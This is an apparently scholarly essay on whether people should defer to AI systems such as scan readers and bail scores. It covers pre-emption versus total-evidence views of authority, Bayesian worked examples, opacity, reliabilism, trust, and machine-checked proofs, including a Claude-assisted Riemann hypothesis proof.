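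The outcome in the model depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps, and the pair beats either alone until the AI becomes so good that her errors in using it outweigh what her knowledge adds. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because she double-counts the evidence they share. The pair becomes the best option only once the AI has improved enough, and as the AI improves further, it eventually does better alone. With high overlap, the pair is never the best option, so the person should decide alone until the AI is better than she is, and the AI should decide alone after that.

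In all three cases, the AI eventually does better alone, assuming the person never gets better at using it. Someone who learned to discount the evidence that she and the AI both have could keep adding to its accuracy as long as she had information it lacked.

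## Whether to replace one's own reasons or weigh them with the algorithm's

Suppose a doctor thinks a scan is clear, but an AI that is usually more accurate reports pneumonia. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own reasons. According to the pre-emption view, the answer of a better-placed source replaces her reasons on that question, while according to the total evidence view, it is one weighty reason to combine with all the others. The debate was originally about human authorities, and some philosophers have since applied it to machines.

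### From legal authority to belief

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of pre-emption in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to explain the authority of law and government. When two people bring a dispute to an arbitrator, she should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what their contract says. Once she has ruled, they should act on the ruling instead of their own reading of the contract. If each of them obeyed only when the ruling matched that reading, they would have gained nothing by going to her. Raz thought an authority is normally justified if you will act better on the reasons that apply to you by following its directives than by weighing those reasons yourself.

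In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief. According to her summary in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014), an authority's belief is a reason for you to share it, and this reason replaces your other reasons. You may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. She allows that an inanimate object such as a GPS device can be an authority in this sense, though she thinks trust between people gives human authority something extra.

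A person can replace a reason and still remember it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh the hurry against the law.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption is about accuracy. Suppose the doctor reads 70 percent of scans correctly and the AI reads 90 percent correctly. If she always adopts the AI's answer, she will be right 90 percent of the time, but if she uses her own answer in a random fifth of cases, that falls to 86 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70). Raz makes the same point about someone who gives an authority's verdict extra weight but sometimes still sides with himself. In those cases he makes mistakes at his own higher rate, so he can match the authority's accuracy only by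 letting its verdict replace his own.

Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which subjects predict the next colour of a light that flashes green 75 percent of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green on only about 75 percent of trials, which makes them right about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

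The argument holds however the doctor's mistakes are related to the AI's. Over 1,000 scans, the AI is right 200 more times than she is, so it must be right in 200 more of their disagreements. If she chooses at random when to trust herself in those disagreements, she will on average be less accurate than if she always followed the AI. But Raz assumed that she has no other relevant information, and with such information she might choose well.

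Lackey replies that a person who follows the authority *except* when she knows it is wrong will do better than one who always follows it, and that she can recognise such cases only by using her own background knowledge. Lackey also points out that always following an authority doesn't require replacing any reasons. The doctor could treat the AI's answer as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her own reasons, and she would still be right 90 percent of the time. The track-record argument therefore supports a policy about which answer to accept, but it doesn't settle whether the AI's answer should replace her reasons or outweigh them.

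### What a person may lose by replacing reasons

Lackey's best-known objection concerns bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders know better than she does, because the group also taught her how to judge. Pre-emption then seems to make her beliefs rational and to exclude the evidence against them. Jäger answers that if an authority must actually be in a better position to know, these leaders are not authorities. This defends the definition but, as Jäger admits, doesn't help people who pick the wrong authorities. A hospital has a similar problem if all it knows about an AI comes from the company selling it.

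A person who relies wholly on an authority also has little reason to collect evidence or think it through. If she later rejects the authority, Lackey argues, she will lack much of the evidence she needs to form her own view. Judges who had let a risk score replace their own assessments would have been in this position when the mid-Atlantic city stopped using its score in 2020.

Katherine Dormandy's objection concerns cases in which the authority agrees with you. As Jäger explains it, a belief usually has more support when it rests on both your own good reason and the authority's opinion than when it rests on the opinion alone. If the doctor already has good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia when the AI reports it, pre-emption requires her to stop basing her belief on those grounds. If the hospital then discovers that the AI's report came from another patient's scan, she has to reassess the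 diagnosis, whereas her belief would still be justified if she had kept both reasons.

Jäger's own objection is that people want understanding from authorities as well as true beliefs. Understanding a subject involves seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together. Good teachers therefore help pupils see which of their reasons were sound, and don't want them to replace all their reasons with "the teacher says so". Jäger calls such authorities Socratic, because Plato's Socrates improved other people's understanding even though he often lacked the answer himself.

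In a related case, Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a colleague's word and without having seen the test results. Lackey accepts that Matilda may *know* the diagnosis, but argues that she shouldn't assert it as an expert because she can't answer questions about it. A doctor who passes on an AI's bare diagnosis is in the same position. This objection to pre-emption is strong for professionals who have to explain their decisions, but weaker for someone who only needs the right answer, such as a driver choosing a route.

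### Pre-emption as ordinary loss of evidence

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend pre-emption without relying on the comparison with law. They use defeaters, which are pieces of information that cancel or weaken your reason to believe something. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an *undercutting* defeater shows that your evidence doesn't support the belief, whether or not it is true. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of widgets that look red. Once you learn that a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, and looking longer won't help.

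Grundmann argues that an expert's judgement undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way. The expert has probably considered everything the layperson has noticed, and has evaluated it better. If the layperson now adds her own evidence to the expert's conclusion, she will count it twice or weigh it badly, and will move away from the better estimate. This holds only if she has no reason to think that

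- she has relevant evidence the expert lacks,
- the expert's judgement rests on matters outside the expert's field, or
- the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer.

This version also changes what a layperson can do when an expert says something that seems absurd. Zagzebski holds that an outrageous claim can make you stop regarding its source as an authority. Lackey objects that judging a claim outrageous means weighing it against your other evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann agrees that once an expert's verdict has cancelled your evidence, that evidence can't overturn the verdict. In his view, a claim's seeming absurd isn't enough to justify rejecting it, since a logic student may find an argument obviously invalid and still have to accept his instructor's word that it is valid. The student could reject the instructor's claim for reasons from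 outside her expertise, such as learning that most other logicians disagree with her.

The argument for replacing your own reasons with an expert's is weak where it assumes that the expert has considered your evidence. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but it isn't clear that the instructor knew his reasons. It is easier to check what some algorithms have considered than what a person has. Kentucky's bail score uses only the answers to twelve questions, so a judge can quickly see whether it used a particular fact. With a model that processes a patient's whole record, a doctor may know that the input included a fact but not whether the fact affected the output.

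Arnon Keren defends pre-emption with an argument about trust. When someone tells you something, they invite you to trust them, and trusting them involves not guarding against their being wrong. If you keep weighing your own evidence, you are still guarding against it. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren's argument doesn't show when it is rational to trust a speaker completely. The argument also fits people better than machines, because a risk score isn't an invitation to trust. The case for replacing your own reasons with an algorithm's therefore has to rest on how its evidence relates to yours.

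### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is right, given its answer and the doctor's. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before anyone reads the scan, the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 70 percent, whether or not the patient is ill, and their mistakes are independent. An answer of pneumonia from the AI multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 90/10, or 9, and an answer of no pneumonia from the doctor then multiplies them by 30/70. The odds become 27 to 7, a probability of about 79 percent. If both answer pneumonia, the odds are 9 × 70/30, or 21 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

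The doctor should accept the AI's answer whether or not her own judgment agrees with it, as pre-emption recommends. But pre-emption would leave her 90 percent confident in both cases, which is too high when she disagrees and too low when she agrees.

The result changes if the AI has already used all the doctor's evidence, and used it better. Her reading might then be just a less reliable copy of the AI's. Suppose she reaches the AI's answer three quarters of the time, and her slips have nothing to do with whether the AI is right. Her accuracy is still 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10, or 70 percent. These are the expected results for 1,000 patients:

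| | Independent mistakes | Doctor's reading is a less reliable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 675 |
| Only the AI right | 270 | 225 |
| Only the doctor right | 70 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 75 |
| AI's accuracy when they agree | 95% | 90% |
| AI's accuracy when they disagree | 79% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the doctor's opinion adds nothing, and pre-emption gives exactly the right confidence. The disagreement between the two views therefore depends largely on a factual question, which is how independent the doctor's judgment is of the AI's. The doctor can't answer it from her own success rate, which is 70 percent in both columns. A hospital could answer it by recording the doctor's answer, the AI's answer and the eventual diagnosis, then checking how often the AI is right when the two disagree.

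People who look at the same evidence can still make partly independent mistakes. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, describes a patient who hears from a medical intern and an expert physician after both have read the same test results. Leonard thinks the intern's agreement should make the patient slightly more confident in the physician's diagnosis, and the intern's dissent slightly less. Pre-emption implies that the intern's opinion should make no difference once the physician has spoken. Whether Leonard is right depends on why the physician is sometimes wrong. A second reader can catch a misread test, but can't help if the test itself is misleading.

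Leonard also considers a compromise, motivated by Dormandy's work, in which an authority's answer replaces only the reasons against it. The doctor's agreement could then raise her confidence in the AI's answer, but her disagreement couldn't lower it. This can't be right as a general rule, because if the AI is right 90 percent of the time overall and 95 percent of the time when she agrees, it must be right less than 90 percent of the time when she disagrees.

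The difference in confidence matters when a doctor has to act. Suppose a treatment is worth its risks only when the chance of pneumonia is above 85 percent. When the doctor and the algorithm disagree, a doctor who replaces her reasons with the algorithm's will give the treatment, while one who weighs them together won't.

She could also suspend judgement, an option that Keren thinks the track-record argument overlooks. If she and the AI make mistakes independently and she suspends judgement whenever they disagree, she will form 630 true beliefs and 30 false ones per 1,000 patients. Always believing the AI would give her 900 true and 100 false. Suspending judgement avoids 70 false beliefs but loses 270 true ones, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also report that the evidence is inconclusive,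 and that it is best to follow this advice too. An AI can report this only if its designers let it abstain.

### Default deference with four exceptions

Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems that qualify as epistemic authorities, which Rico Hauswald calls artificial epistemic authorities. Lange thinks pre-emption is especially tempting for such systems because they can be more accurate than any expert and don't get tired. But he argues that the standard objections also become stronger:

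- People may infer from a system's success rate that it has already considered whatever they know.
- Systems that select what people see can entrench false beliefs without anyone noticing, and their answers lack the hesitation or inconsistency that might give a human expert away.
- A system that returns only an answer gives a doctor nothing to put in place of the medical reasoning she sets aside.

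Lange's second point is too strong for systems like a bail score or a scan reader. Some display a confidence score, and researchers can run a fixed system on thousands of old cases and study its mistakes. Doing the same for one judge could take more than 15 years. These systems do show signs of failure, but an auditor can see them more easily than someone looking at a single answer. Lange's third point is harder to answer, and it raises the separate question of whether a system nobody understands can be an authority at all.

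Lange's own proposal is to defer to such a system by default, and to withhold or reconsider deference if any of four defeaters is present:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system, as when a hospital uses a model tested on adults to read a child's scan.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as the finding that a score meant to measure health needs was predicting costs.
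- **Conflict with a comparable authority.** An equally reliable expert or AI disagrees. If two sources are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a disagreement between them leaves even odds even.
- **New evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as Meehl's broken leg.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the AI's answer adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice it is close to pre-emption with exceptions. When no defeater is present, the user adopts the AI's answer, and her own reading of the evidence makes no difference. The exception for new evidence matches one of Grundmann's conditions, and he also lets a layperson reject an expert's claim because other experts disagree. A doctor would usually accept the same answers whether she followed Lange or Grundmann.

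On a full total evidence view, the doctor would also adjust her confidence when no defeater is present. Suppose a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with the AI, and the colleague's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The colleague is not a comparable authority, so under Lange's rule the doctor should still defer to the AI. Yet with even prior odds, the colleague's dissent lowers the probability that the AI is right from 90 to 69 percent.

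The exception for new evidence is also too broad. The mid-Atlantic judges nearly always had a report with details the bail score didn't use, so the exception would have let them reconsider almost every recommendation. It should depend on how strong the new evidence is. If a system's answer is 90 percent likely to be right, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1, so a new fact should reverse the answer only if it favours the alternative by more than 9 to 1. A broken leg easily meets that standard, unlike a defendant's missing telephone number.

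Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that if you trust how an advisor responds to evidence but know something she doesn't, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she knew it too. With an algorithm, you can sometimes find out what it would conclude. A Kentucky official who learned that a defendant had a history of drug abuse could add 2 points and read off the new category. Lange similarly suggests giving an AI the missing information and asking for an updated assessment. If the system has no way to take in a fact, the user has to judge its importance herself.

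### How well a person has to spot defeaters

As with Meehl's broken legs, exceptions help only if people apply them to the right cases, and how selective they have to be depends on how accurate the system is. Let *a* be the system's accuracy on questions with two possible answers, *h* the share of its mistakes that a person overrides, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overrides. Then

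Final accuracy = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *h*

An expert's overrides raise accuracy above the system's own rate, *a*, only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *h* is the share of the system's mistakes she overrides and *f* is the share of its correct answers she overrides. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer. If she catches 45 of its 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, she can override at most 44 of its 900 correct answers. For a system that is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. As a system improves, an expert therefore has to become much more selective about overriding it, even if her own skill stays the same.

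Lackey's rule of following an authority except when you *know* it is wrong meets this standard by definition. But people can only follow a different rule, which is to override the authority when they *think* they know it is wrong. When the radiologists in the knee MRI study kept their own answer against the AI's, they were wrong more often than right, so they would have done better to replace their own judgment with the AI's.

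Lange argues that his rule gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, because somebody has to notice the defeaters. That doesn't have to be the person making the decision. A hospital can let a system read scans only from the kinds of patients it was validated on. Auditors can look for bias across thousands of cases, and a second system can flag disagreements. The doctor would then mainly have to watch for new evidence about her patient, the defeater she is best placed to notice.

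### Choosing a source without expertise

For a complete novice, whose own guess is right half the time, pre-emption and weighing give the same result. Her opinion multiplies the odds by 50/50, or 1, so a source that is right 90 percent of the time stays at 90 percent whether or not she agrees with it. She still has to find out which source is that accurate.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this problem in a 2001 paper about a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people judge their expertise (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A patient whose doctor and AI disagree could use the same kinds of evidence, though some would help her more than others.

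She can't easily use the arguments because she can't check their medical claims. She may notice that one side never answers the other's objections, but Goldman warned that a quick and smooth reply is a poor sign of knowledge, especially from a chatbot that can argue fluently for either diagnosis. Counting supporters can also mislead her. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would repeat whatever he said. Similarly, ten clinics that use the same AI give her roughly one opinion.

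Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. She can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Algorithms can provide this kind of evidence, since someone can run them on many cases with known outcomes. But a patient still has to trust whoever reports the results, and an overall success rate may hide poor performance on patients like her.

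Lackey suggests judging experts as advisors. Even if you can't tell which expert is more reliable, you can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens and takes your concerns seriously. These qualities help a patient understand her options, and they matter a great deal if the decision depends on her values. But they are weak evidence about which diagnosis is correct, and Lackey says that an advisor also has to be reliable.

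A novice can turn some of Lange's defeaters into questions. Without knowing any medicine, the patient can ask whether anyone has tested the system on people of her age with her condition, and whether another specialist who hasn't seen its answer reaches the same diagnosis. She can also mention anything unusual about her history and ask whether the system had that information. But she will need someone else to judge how much the answers matter.

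## Whether a system nobody understands can be an authority

A patient who can't judge a diagnosis herself can ask whether somebody has checked the system that made it. But with many AI systems, nobody can follow how the system got from the scan to the answer, not even the engineers who built it. Philosophers call this opacity. Some think a good track record makes up for it. Others think an authority must understand its subject, know what causes what, or be something people can properly trust.

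### Secrecy, skill and size

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take up the definition of opacity that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. She may have no access to some steps, or there may be too many for her to check. A process is *essentially* opaque to her if no one with her natural limits could know all those elements.

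Whether a system is opaque depends on the person. An engineer who knows a chip's circuits and writes a few instructions that print "hello world" can justify every step, so the program isn't opaque to her, though it is to most people who run it. No human could justify every step of a large simulation.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity in algorithms, each needing a different remedy. A company may keep its rules secret, as Google did with its search ranking, and disclosure would fix that. The rules may be public but written in code that most people can't read, and training would help with that. Or the model may be too complex to understand. If Google DeepMind published every number in its hurricane model and taught the forecasters to program, they still couldn't work out from the numbers why it predicted that a storm would head towards Florida. A judge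 who looks up the twelve questions in Kentucky's bail score faces none of these problems.

Some computer scientists think complexity is a sign of bad engineering. Julian Newman argues that well-designed software isn't opaque, because it consists of modules that people can test and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from people working on the next. Newman's argument is even weaker for neural networks, because training sets their internal numbers and no programmer divides them into modules.

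### The case that reliability is enough

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whether or not you know how it works.

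Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's view to computers and call it computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing the result of a computation if the computation is reliable, even if she can't follow it. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not the believer can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for thinking that the tests of reliability are themselves reliable. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If its random-number generator has a hidden pattern, nobody should believe the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

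They list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks that the results match the world closely enough for the intended use.
- **Robustness.** Models built in different ways give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations linked by travel.
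- **History.** The method has a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists find the results credible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, because one expert's view can be idiosyncratic.

Their account fits a simulation better than a scan reader. A simulation starts from written equations, so a programmer can check the code against them. There are no equations for what pneumonia looks like. Developers can verify that the software runs the network properly, but they must rely almost entirely on validation to show that its readings are accurate, and validation covers only patients who resemble the ones in the test. Robustness is also weaker evidence if several networks learned from the same scans, because they may share the same mistakes.

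In 2021 Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI. They doubted that transparency would solve the problem, because people would also need grounds to believe a second program that explains the first. They also thought a doctor could be justified in believing an AI's output but not in acting on it, since treatment also depends on what the patient values.

### Success in a team as evidence

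A patient usually receives an answer that a doctor and an AI produced together. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Durán and two coauthors therefore propose judging the reliability of the pair as a single process. They count a history of synergy, in which the pair did better than either partner alone, as technical evidence of reliability, along with other measures such as how stable the pair's accuracy is. They also ask whether the task and the data make medical sense, and whether the hospital trains users, monitors errors and tells doctors when the software changes.

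Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, as they acknowledge. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. And two poor predictors can achieve synergy:

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 55% | 58% | 62% | Yes |
| Clinic B | 88% | 95% | 93% | No |

A patient should obviously prefer clinic B. She needs to know how often the doctor and the AI together are right about patients like her. Once she knows that, she gains little from learning that each would have done worse alone. Synergy is more useful to the hospital, as a reason to keep both. But establishing it takes a lot of work, because the hospital has to record the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, and an update to the AI can make the old record out of date.

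### Whether an authority has to understand

Clocks and calculators are extremely reliable, but people don't usually treat them as authorities, as they do doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* classes them as "cognitive artifacts", which help people do a mental task more reliably. So reliability may be enough to justify a belief without making its source an authority.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, make authority depend on expertise. They start from virtue epistemology, which evaluates knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On this view, an expert has to understand her field. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, summarise this requirement as being able to recognise that something is true, appreciate why that matters and act on it. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that AI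 systems can't do this, however accurate they are, so their accuracy creates no duty to rely on them. On its account, though, the combination of a person and an AI that she has properly made her own can become an expert and an authority.

Human experts who can't explain themselves can still meet this standard, because understanding doesn't require a talent for explanation. A fire commander may order a crew out of a building seconds before the floor collapses and be unable to say what alarmed him. You can still ask him what he would do if the wind changed or the building were made of steel, and if his answers are good, he understands fires.

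Pigeons are a harder case for reliabilists. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues reported that pigeons, after about two weeks of training with food rewards, could tell malignant from benign breast tissue in microscope images about 85 percent of the time. A strict reliabilist has to accept a belief based on the birds' choices if those choices are accurate enough. That seems right, but few people would call the pigeons experts on cancer. They can't notice that a slide is from the wrong patient or say what to test next.

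A scan reader that returns only a label is in much the same position as the pigeons, but a user can ask a general-purpose AI model the kind of question she would ask the commander. One such model, Anthropic's Claude, did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released in November 2026. Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. Anyone who maintains that such a system shows no intellectual ability has to define ability by something other than what the system can do, such as having beliefs or caring about the truth. The case is also awkward for the idea of a combined expert, because Alpöge hadn't mastered the parts of the argument that Claude worked out.

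Denying that AI is an expert also doesn't show that it lacks authority, since a source can be an authority without being an expert, like the student of Baltic literature. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that AI can be a source of authority whether or not it is an expert, and that it may turn out to be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Even the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a notice of the paper by Ferrario and his coauthors, allows AI a "weak authority" in certain contexts.

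### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Kerasidou and Kerasidou object to medical AI on different grounds. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who thinks a doctor's authority comes from the practice she has learned. On this view, patients should listen to her because she knows how medicine gathers and tests evidence, and can help them see what counts as a good reason. Doctors trained in that practice look for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without a theory of what produces them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that accuracy doesn't give an AI medical authority, and that it should remain one of the doctor's tools.

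The bioethicist Alex John London had already raised the difficulty that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it relieves pain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medical researchers try to close such gaps in understanding, for example with randomised trials, and that dropping this aim would put practical reasons ahead of reasons for belief.

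But a randomised trial can show *that* a treatment causes an improvement without showing *how*. Evidence-based medicine ranks such trials at the top of its hierarchy and reasoning about mechanisms near the bottom, as Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves explain. An opaque AI can pass the same kind of trial. In a Swedish trial that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, about 80,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists working with an AI that sorted the scans by risk. With the AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44 percent less reading. These results don't show that using the AI saves more lives, but they are causal evidence about using it, of the same type that supports lithium.

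The objection is stronger where nobody has run a trial and a hospital wants to act on a correlation. In the 1990s, a team trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have sent home patients whose low risk depended on that care. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with colleagues in 2015. The team noticed the pattern because this model consisted of readable rules. They also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

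A reliabilist can say that the model was never reliable for deciding whom to admit, and validation is supposed to test a model for its intended use. Its accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem, which the team found by reading the model and knowing something about hospitals. Understanding a model can therefore provide evidence about its reliability, and this matters most when acting on a prediction changes the conditions that made it accurate. A system that looks for tumours in scans carries less of this risk, because the decision to treat doesn't change whether the tumour was there.

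### Trusting and relying

Durán and Formanek write of "trust" in results, but many philosophers use that word for something more than reliance. In Annette Baier's classic example from 1986, Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* likewise describes trust as relying on others while expecting them to act both competently and in good faith.

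On that definition, a risk score can't be an object of trust, because it can't act in good or bad faith. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, sets out a similar position, in which AI applications have a role in producing knowledge but people can only rely on them, because nobody can hold an application responsible. A less demanding definition would allow people to trust a risk score. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed that trusting an AI means giving it discretionary power over a particular task. A hospital can do that, but the panel also said that trust exposes people to betrayal, which is hard to attribute to software.

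Good faith covers situations that a success rate doesn't. If a radiologist realises later that she misread your scan, you can expect her to call you, but an automated scan reader won't reopen your case unless someone has set up a procedure for it. People who rely on an AI therefore also have to trust the people around it: the company that reports the test results, and the hospital that is supposed to notice when the system no longer performs as well as it did in the tests. Opacity makes this trust more important, because a patient who can't inspect the system has only the company's and the hospital's word for how well it works.

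Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, traces much of the dispute to vocabulary. On most accounts, giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, and an epistemic authority is someone who gives testimony from superior knowledge. If current AI systems have no mental states, they can't literally be authorities. Philosophers could revise these concepts to include AI, but Bell thinks this does little to answer the questions people actually have. He prefers to reason about an AI *as if* it were a human witness, using the similarities that matter for the question and watching for the differences. This works well for asking which of two systems to believe, but badly for asking whether one of them will admit a mistake, because AI systems and human witnesses aren't similar in that respect.

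### A proof that a small program can check

You can sometimes be almost certain that an opaque source is right even if it has no track record. Suppose a stranger says that 8,051 isn't a prime number. If she adds that it equals 83 × 97, you can check by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how often she has been right before. The factors are a certificate, which is information that lets you check an answer with much less work than it took to find it.

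Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, came with a certificate of this kind. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read them, so the proof is essentially opaque to people. But Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, can check it step by step. The kernel has a few logical rules, such as the one that lets you conclude B from A and "if A, then B". It accepts a step only if the step follows by those rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. How Claude came up with a step doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it. Even if 99 of every 100 proofs Claude tried had been wrong, a sound checker would have rejected those 99.

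Readers therefore no longer have to trust the author to believe the result, but they do have to trust the checker, the assumptions and the statement of the theorem.

Like any software, the checker can have bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers that examined the proof have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The reviewers also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. These safeguards form the chain of reliable processes that Durán and Formanek ask for, and they are far stronger than anything available for a scan reader.

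A proof can also assume something it should have proved. Reviewers of the Riemann proof found no such assumptions, but a later extension by the organisation Axiom Math shows why reviewers have to look for them. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the extension passed the computer check but relies on three outside results, and somebody still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

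Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim written in the file, but not that the claim is the famous problem. If the file defined "prime" wrongly, the kernel would accept a proof of a different theorem. People have to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean. Here they had a good starting point, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They wrote it before the proof existed, so they couldn't have adjusted it to suit the proof. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

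A certificate can make mathematicians certain that a theorem is true before they understand why. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the proof that runs to about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in a little over five working weeks, so it is no longer too long for a person to read. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports them as saying that no mathematician had read it all. Reading every line would still not explain why the argument works. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out its main idea in 15 steps. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his longer account, a 265-page draft written with help from several AI systems, as still incomplete.

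Experts have also relied on computer checkers for work by people. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, did not consider his own standing enough to establish that one of his proofs was correct, and nobody else knew the area well enough to verify it. In 2020 he asked the community that writes computer-checkable mathematics to examine it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed the proof after half a year.

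### Why predictions about people have no certificate

A program could verify, in Durán and Formanek's sense, that a Kentucky defendant's answers add up to 14 points and that 14 counts as high risk. That wouldn't show that people with 14 points miss court more often than people with 12, because how defendants behave can't be deduced from axioms. Only data on who missed court can show that, and courts never have this data for the people they jail.

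A single outcome doesn't settle whether a probability was right. If a defendant with a 30 percent risk of missing his hearing turns up, the estimate may have been good or bad. A court has to look at many defendants with the same estimate and count how many turned up. That gives a success rate for the group, which applies to the next defendant only if he resembles the earlier ones. A proof accepted by a proof assistant's kernel doesn't depend on such a resemblance.

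Some medical predictions come closer to having a certificate. If an AI calls a skin lesion malignant, a doctor can take a sample for a pathologist to examine, so it matters little how the AI reached its answer. But doctors normally don't take a sample when the AI calls a lesion harmless, so a missed cancer may not be discovered for months. A hospital could follow up a random selection of the patients it sent home, but this would again give it only a success rate, not proof about any individual patient.

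## What makes people follow or reject algorithmic advice

Most predictions about people come without proof that they are correct, so recipients must decide how much to rely on them. Psychologists were studying this choice in cockpits and control rooms long before modern AI. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people abandon an algorithm that predicts better than they do, while in others they prefer its advice to a person's or follow it when they could have noticed it was wrong.

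### Misuse, disuse and well-matched trust

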